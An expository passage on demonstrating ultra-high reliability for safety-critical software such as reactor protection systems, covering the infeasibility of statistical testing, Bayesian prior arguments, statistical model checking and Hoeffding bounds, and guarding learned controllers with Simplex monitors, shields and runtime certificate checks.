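*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that UK nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed an assumed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A STUK report quotes a Finnish requirement of 10⁻⁵ for reactor shutdown. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives later, stricter British figures.

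| Requirement | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand, the UK limit for software | 30,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per demand, Finnish reactor shutdown | 300,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ per demand, protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 30 million demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per demand, protection system of the proposed UK EPR | 3 billion demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, critical aircraft systems | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

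The top row is practical because 30,000 demands take three weeks at one simulated demand per minute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has sponsored this kind of statistical testing on the control system of an experimental loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

The tests have to resemble real use, though. In the toy reactor, suppose heat arrives on half the steps and the operator presses the switch on half of them. About 9% of three-step runs then end in a breach, and 31 tests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the operator presses the switch only once in 100,000 steps, reaching 95% takes 1.2 million tests. A model checker finds the breach just as easily in both cases.

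### Attempts to shorten the testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could establish a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies of such a system running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

Removing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the remaining ones show up more and more rarely. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs and extended it to the required level. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

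Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, a system that runs once per second has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing per hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 10⁻². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for all programmers to handle.

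Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A protection system that acts once a year comes closer to meeting these conditions than a flight control system that reads its inputs ten times a second. But a protection system has memory, so a realistic test may need to include the history that led to the demand.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Claiming a higher probability requires strong evidence from another source.

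A good record for the development method doesn't provide strong enough assurance. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next, which is only 90% after eight successes.

### Adding evidence from a proof

A proof can supply some of the missing evidence even if engineers aren't certain that its model is right. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a program that is completely free of dangerous faults with probability 0.9. If it does have a fault, it fails on an unknown proportion q of demands. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that it also survives 100 real demands is

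(0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹¹⁰⁰) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰)

We don't need to know q, because we can use the value that gives the worst result, which is about 1 in 1,000. A program that failed much more often would probably have failed a test, and one that failed much less often would probably survive the next 100 demands anyway. Even in this worst case, the program has a 99.6% chance of surviving those demands. The observer with no prior opinion would put the chance at about 91%.

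Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use this approach to put a system into service gradually. Given 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, they take n failure-free hours as support for another 10n hours of operation. So 10,000 failure-free hours of testing could justify the first 100,000 hours of operation, and those hours, if also failure-free, could then justify a longer period. They acknowledge that the earliest users face the greatest risk.

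Most of the assurance in this argument comes from the engineers' prior confidence in their proof. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives at least a 96% chance of surviving the 10n hours, but the engineers already had 95% confidence in the proof before any testing. If they were too optimistic, a few thousand hours of testing may not correct their estimate.

A prior that looks neutral can still greatly reduce the number of tests required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the example of an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. One who commits only to the probabilities of three broad ranges of failure rate, and otherwise assumes the worst, may need 46,861.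 Both assign the same probabilities to those ranges, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from what the first assessor assumes beyond them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when the result of one test may affect the next, the required amount of testing can become infeasible, or no amount may be enough. Test results may affect one another in this way if a controller isn't reset between tests.

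Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how a small chance of being wrong can dominate the total risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified aircraft models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger's risk on a new model is then up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the bad models. If a separate argument showed that even the bad models had a probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Therefore, when a reactor controller's proof might rest on a wrong model, limiting the damage if the proof is wrong can be more useful than strengthening its conclusion.

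Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini themselves objected in 2011 to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests practical, but that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is realistic and detects wrong answers. For example, a billion simulated demands prove little if the simulator was built on the same misconception as the controller.

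### Estimating the probability of a breach

In statistical model checking, a tool simulates many fixed-length runs of a model with random inputs and checks whether each run violates the requirement. The proportion of runs that violate the requirement is an estimate of the probability of a violation.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of this estimate. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the proportion in n independent runs, then

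P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be within ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence, we make the right-hand side at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) = 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so the toy reactor and a plant with 10⁶¹ states need the same 18,445 runs, although each run of the larger plant takes longer to simulate. Because the method needs only a program that can simulate the system, it also works for nonlinear physics and for neural networks far too large for the tools that enclose sets of states.

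However, it needs a probability for every input. With the switch pressed on half the steps, the toy's three-step breach probability is 0.094, and 18,445 runs would almost certainly give an estimate close to that. With one press in 100,000 steps, the probability is 0.0000025. The same number of runs would then probably include no breach, making the estimate zero. That is within the guaranteed 0.01 of the true value, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from it that the reactor was safe.

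When none of the 18,445 runs is bad, the rule of three gives a lower upper limit than Hoeffding's inequality. It puts the breach probability below 3/18,445, or about 0.00016, with 95% confidence. This limit is still 65 times the true value. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ runs under Hoeffding's inequality, or almost six years at a million runs per second.

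Importance sampling can reduce this number. The tool makes the operator press the switch far more often than in reality, then gives each resulting breach a smaller weight to compensate. This works well if the engineer already suspects the switch, but if they increase the frequency of the wrong event, the dangerous runs stay as rare as before.

Some choices have no sensible probability, such as the order in which rules fire when the engine's documentation doesn't specify it. An exhaustive check covers every order, whereas anyone building a simulation has to make up a frequency for each.

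### Letting a simpler controller take over

Engineers can verify a safeguard that keeps a complex controller from doing harm, instead of verifying the controller itself. The Simplex architecture pairs the complex controller with a simple, verified backup. A monitor lets the complex controller act while the plant is in a recoverable region, meaning a set of states from which the backup can always keep it safe. The backup takes over before the plant can leave that region.

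Suppose a large learned controller decides at every step whether the toy reactor's rods are in or out. With the rods in, the temperature falls by one, or stays at 0. With the rods out, it rises by one if there is heat. The backup always puts the rods in, so the recoverable region is t ≤ 2. The monitor checks what each choice could lead to:

| Temperature | Highest next temperature with rods out | What the monitor does |
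|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Allows either choice |
| 1 | 2 | Allows either choice |
| 2 | 3 | Puts the rods in |

The condition "t is at most 2" is therefore an inductive invariant. The proof treats the learned controller's choice as a free input, so it holds however many weights the controller has. The combination of backup, monitor and plant model still needs an exhaustive proof, which here takes only a few cases.

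The proof fails if the operator's inhibit switch can also block the backup. With a working switch, the backward search found that every state of the original toy model could lead to a breach, so a monitor has no recoverable region to protect. To move the rods, the backup needs its own mechanism that the switch cannot disable.

A shield is a related method that corrects individual actions instead of handing control to a backup. To build one for a finite model, a tool starts with the set of all safe states and removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In each remaining state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set. This calculation is also exhaustive, so a plant with many variables can still cause state explosion, even though the calculation doesn't include the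 learned controller. For continuous plants, a verified barrier function can define the set instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards because they consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components well enough to rule out faults. They also point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, and may itself need machine learning to do so. A reactor guard has an easier task if it can read temperatures and pressures from ordinary instruments.

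### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier certificate that is too large to verify in advance may still be checkable around the plant's current state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that calculates an over-approximation of where the system could go in the next few seconds and checks the certificate only there. If the certificate fails somewhere in that region, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a backup. The monitor needs only limits on what the controller can command, not access to the controller itself.

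One simulation modeled a satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. A conventional tool verified two small certificate networks in 50 and 253 seconds, but gave no answer after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 units. A new monitor found violations in the larger network. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when checking 20 seconds ahead.

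The number of violations the monitor finds depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. For another network, which the conventional tool had already shown to be faulty, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of these warnings may concern places the satellite would never have visited, because the predicted region grows as the monitor looks further ahead.

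The guarantee depends on the monitor finishing every check on time, and an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't prove that it will. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system close to the edge of its certified region may need many more checks, just when the backup has the least time to act. For a reactor, engineers would need a proven limit on how long a check can take, and a proof that the backup can still recover after the slowest one.

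Physical trials can also expose wrong assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, but the limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed to hold in simulation.

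### Designing a controller that can be checked

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by thinking about verification before they build the controller. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recommended that designers plan for both statistical testing and formal proof from the start.

The most basic step is to limit the controller's memory. Suppose a controller stores incoming alarms of five types in a queue. If the queue has room for only eight alarms, it has 488,281 states instead of infinitely many. If the controller's decisions depend only on which types are active, five on/off flags can replace the queue, which leaves 32 states. The flags don't record which alarm came first, which an operator may want to know after an accident. A separate log can keep this information, as long as the controller never reads it.

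A fixed firing order removes another source of states. If a rule engine tries every rule in the same order in each cycle, it doesn't need an agenda, and the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten waiting rules disappear. The function block diagrams in reactor control systems work similarly. But the controller can no longer react first to the most recent event, so an urgent rule may have to wait its turn. The engine also has to guarantee the order, which the version of CLIPS that ran the astronaut's backpack program did not do.

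The largest gain comes from keeping the protection system small and separate. Suppose a complex controller lets a reactor get dangerously hot once a year, and an independent protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. A breach then happens about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole plant would take about 30,000 years without a breach, whereas the protection system can be tested separately with about 30,000 demands without a failure, as long as those demands resemble those the controller actually causes.

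A second protection channel can add assurance, but we can't simply multiply the two channels' failure rates, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. Suppose either of two channels can shut a reactor down. Channel A fails on one demand in 10,000, and channel B, which is simple, has a 1% chance of containing any fault. Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so even if a faulty B fails every time A does, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) lists such two-channel systems among the cases where a probability of perfection makes assessment easier. An exhaustive proof of B is good evidence for the 1% figure, and B may be simple enough for the proof to finish.

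All these safeguards make the plant stop or slow down when it doesn't have to. In the toy example with a learned controller, the monitor inserts the rods whenever the temperature is 2. If heat arrives on half the steps, half of these interventions are unnecessary. If the rods also respond one step late, the monitor has to act at temperature 1 when the rods are still out, even though a breach would require heat on both of the next two steps. Three-quarters of its interventions are then unnecessary, and the reactor spends less time at the temperatures where it produces the most power.

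Extra channels add false shutdowns. If either of two channels can shut a reactor down and each does so wrongly once in ten years, the plant has a false shutdown about every five years. Requiring both channels to agree would prevent most of these, but then a single failed channel could block a necessary shutdown. A reactor can at least be put in a safe condition by shutting it down, even if it needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to be able to fly and land it, which makes the controller much harder to keep simple.
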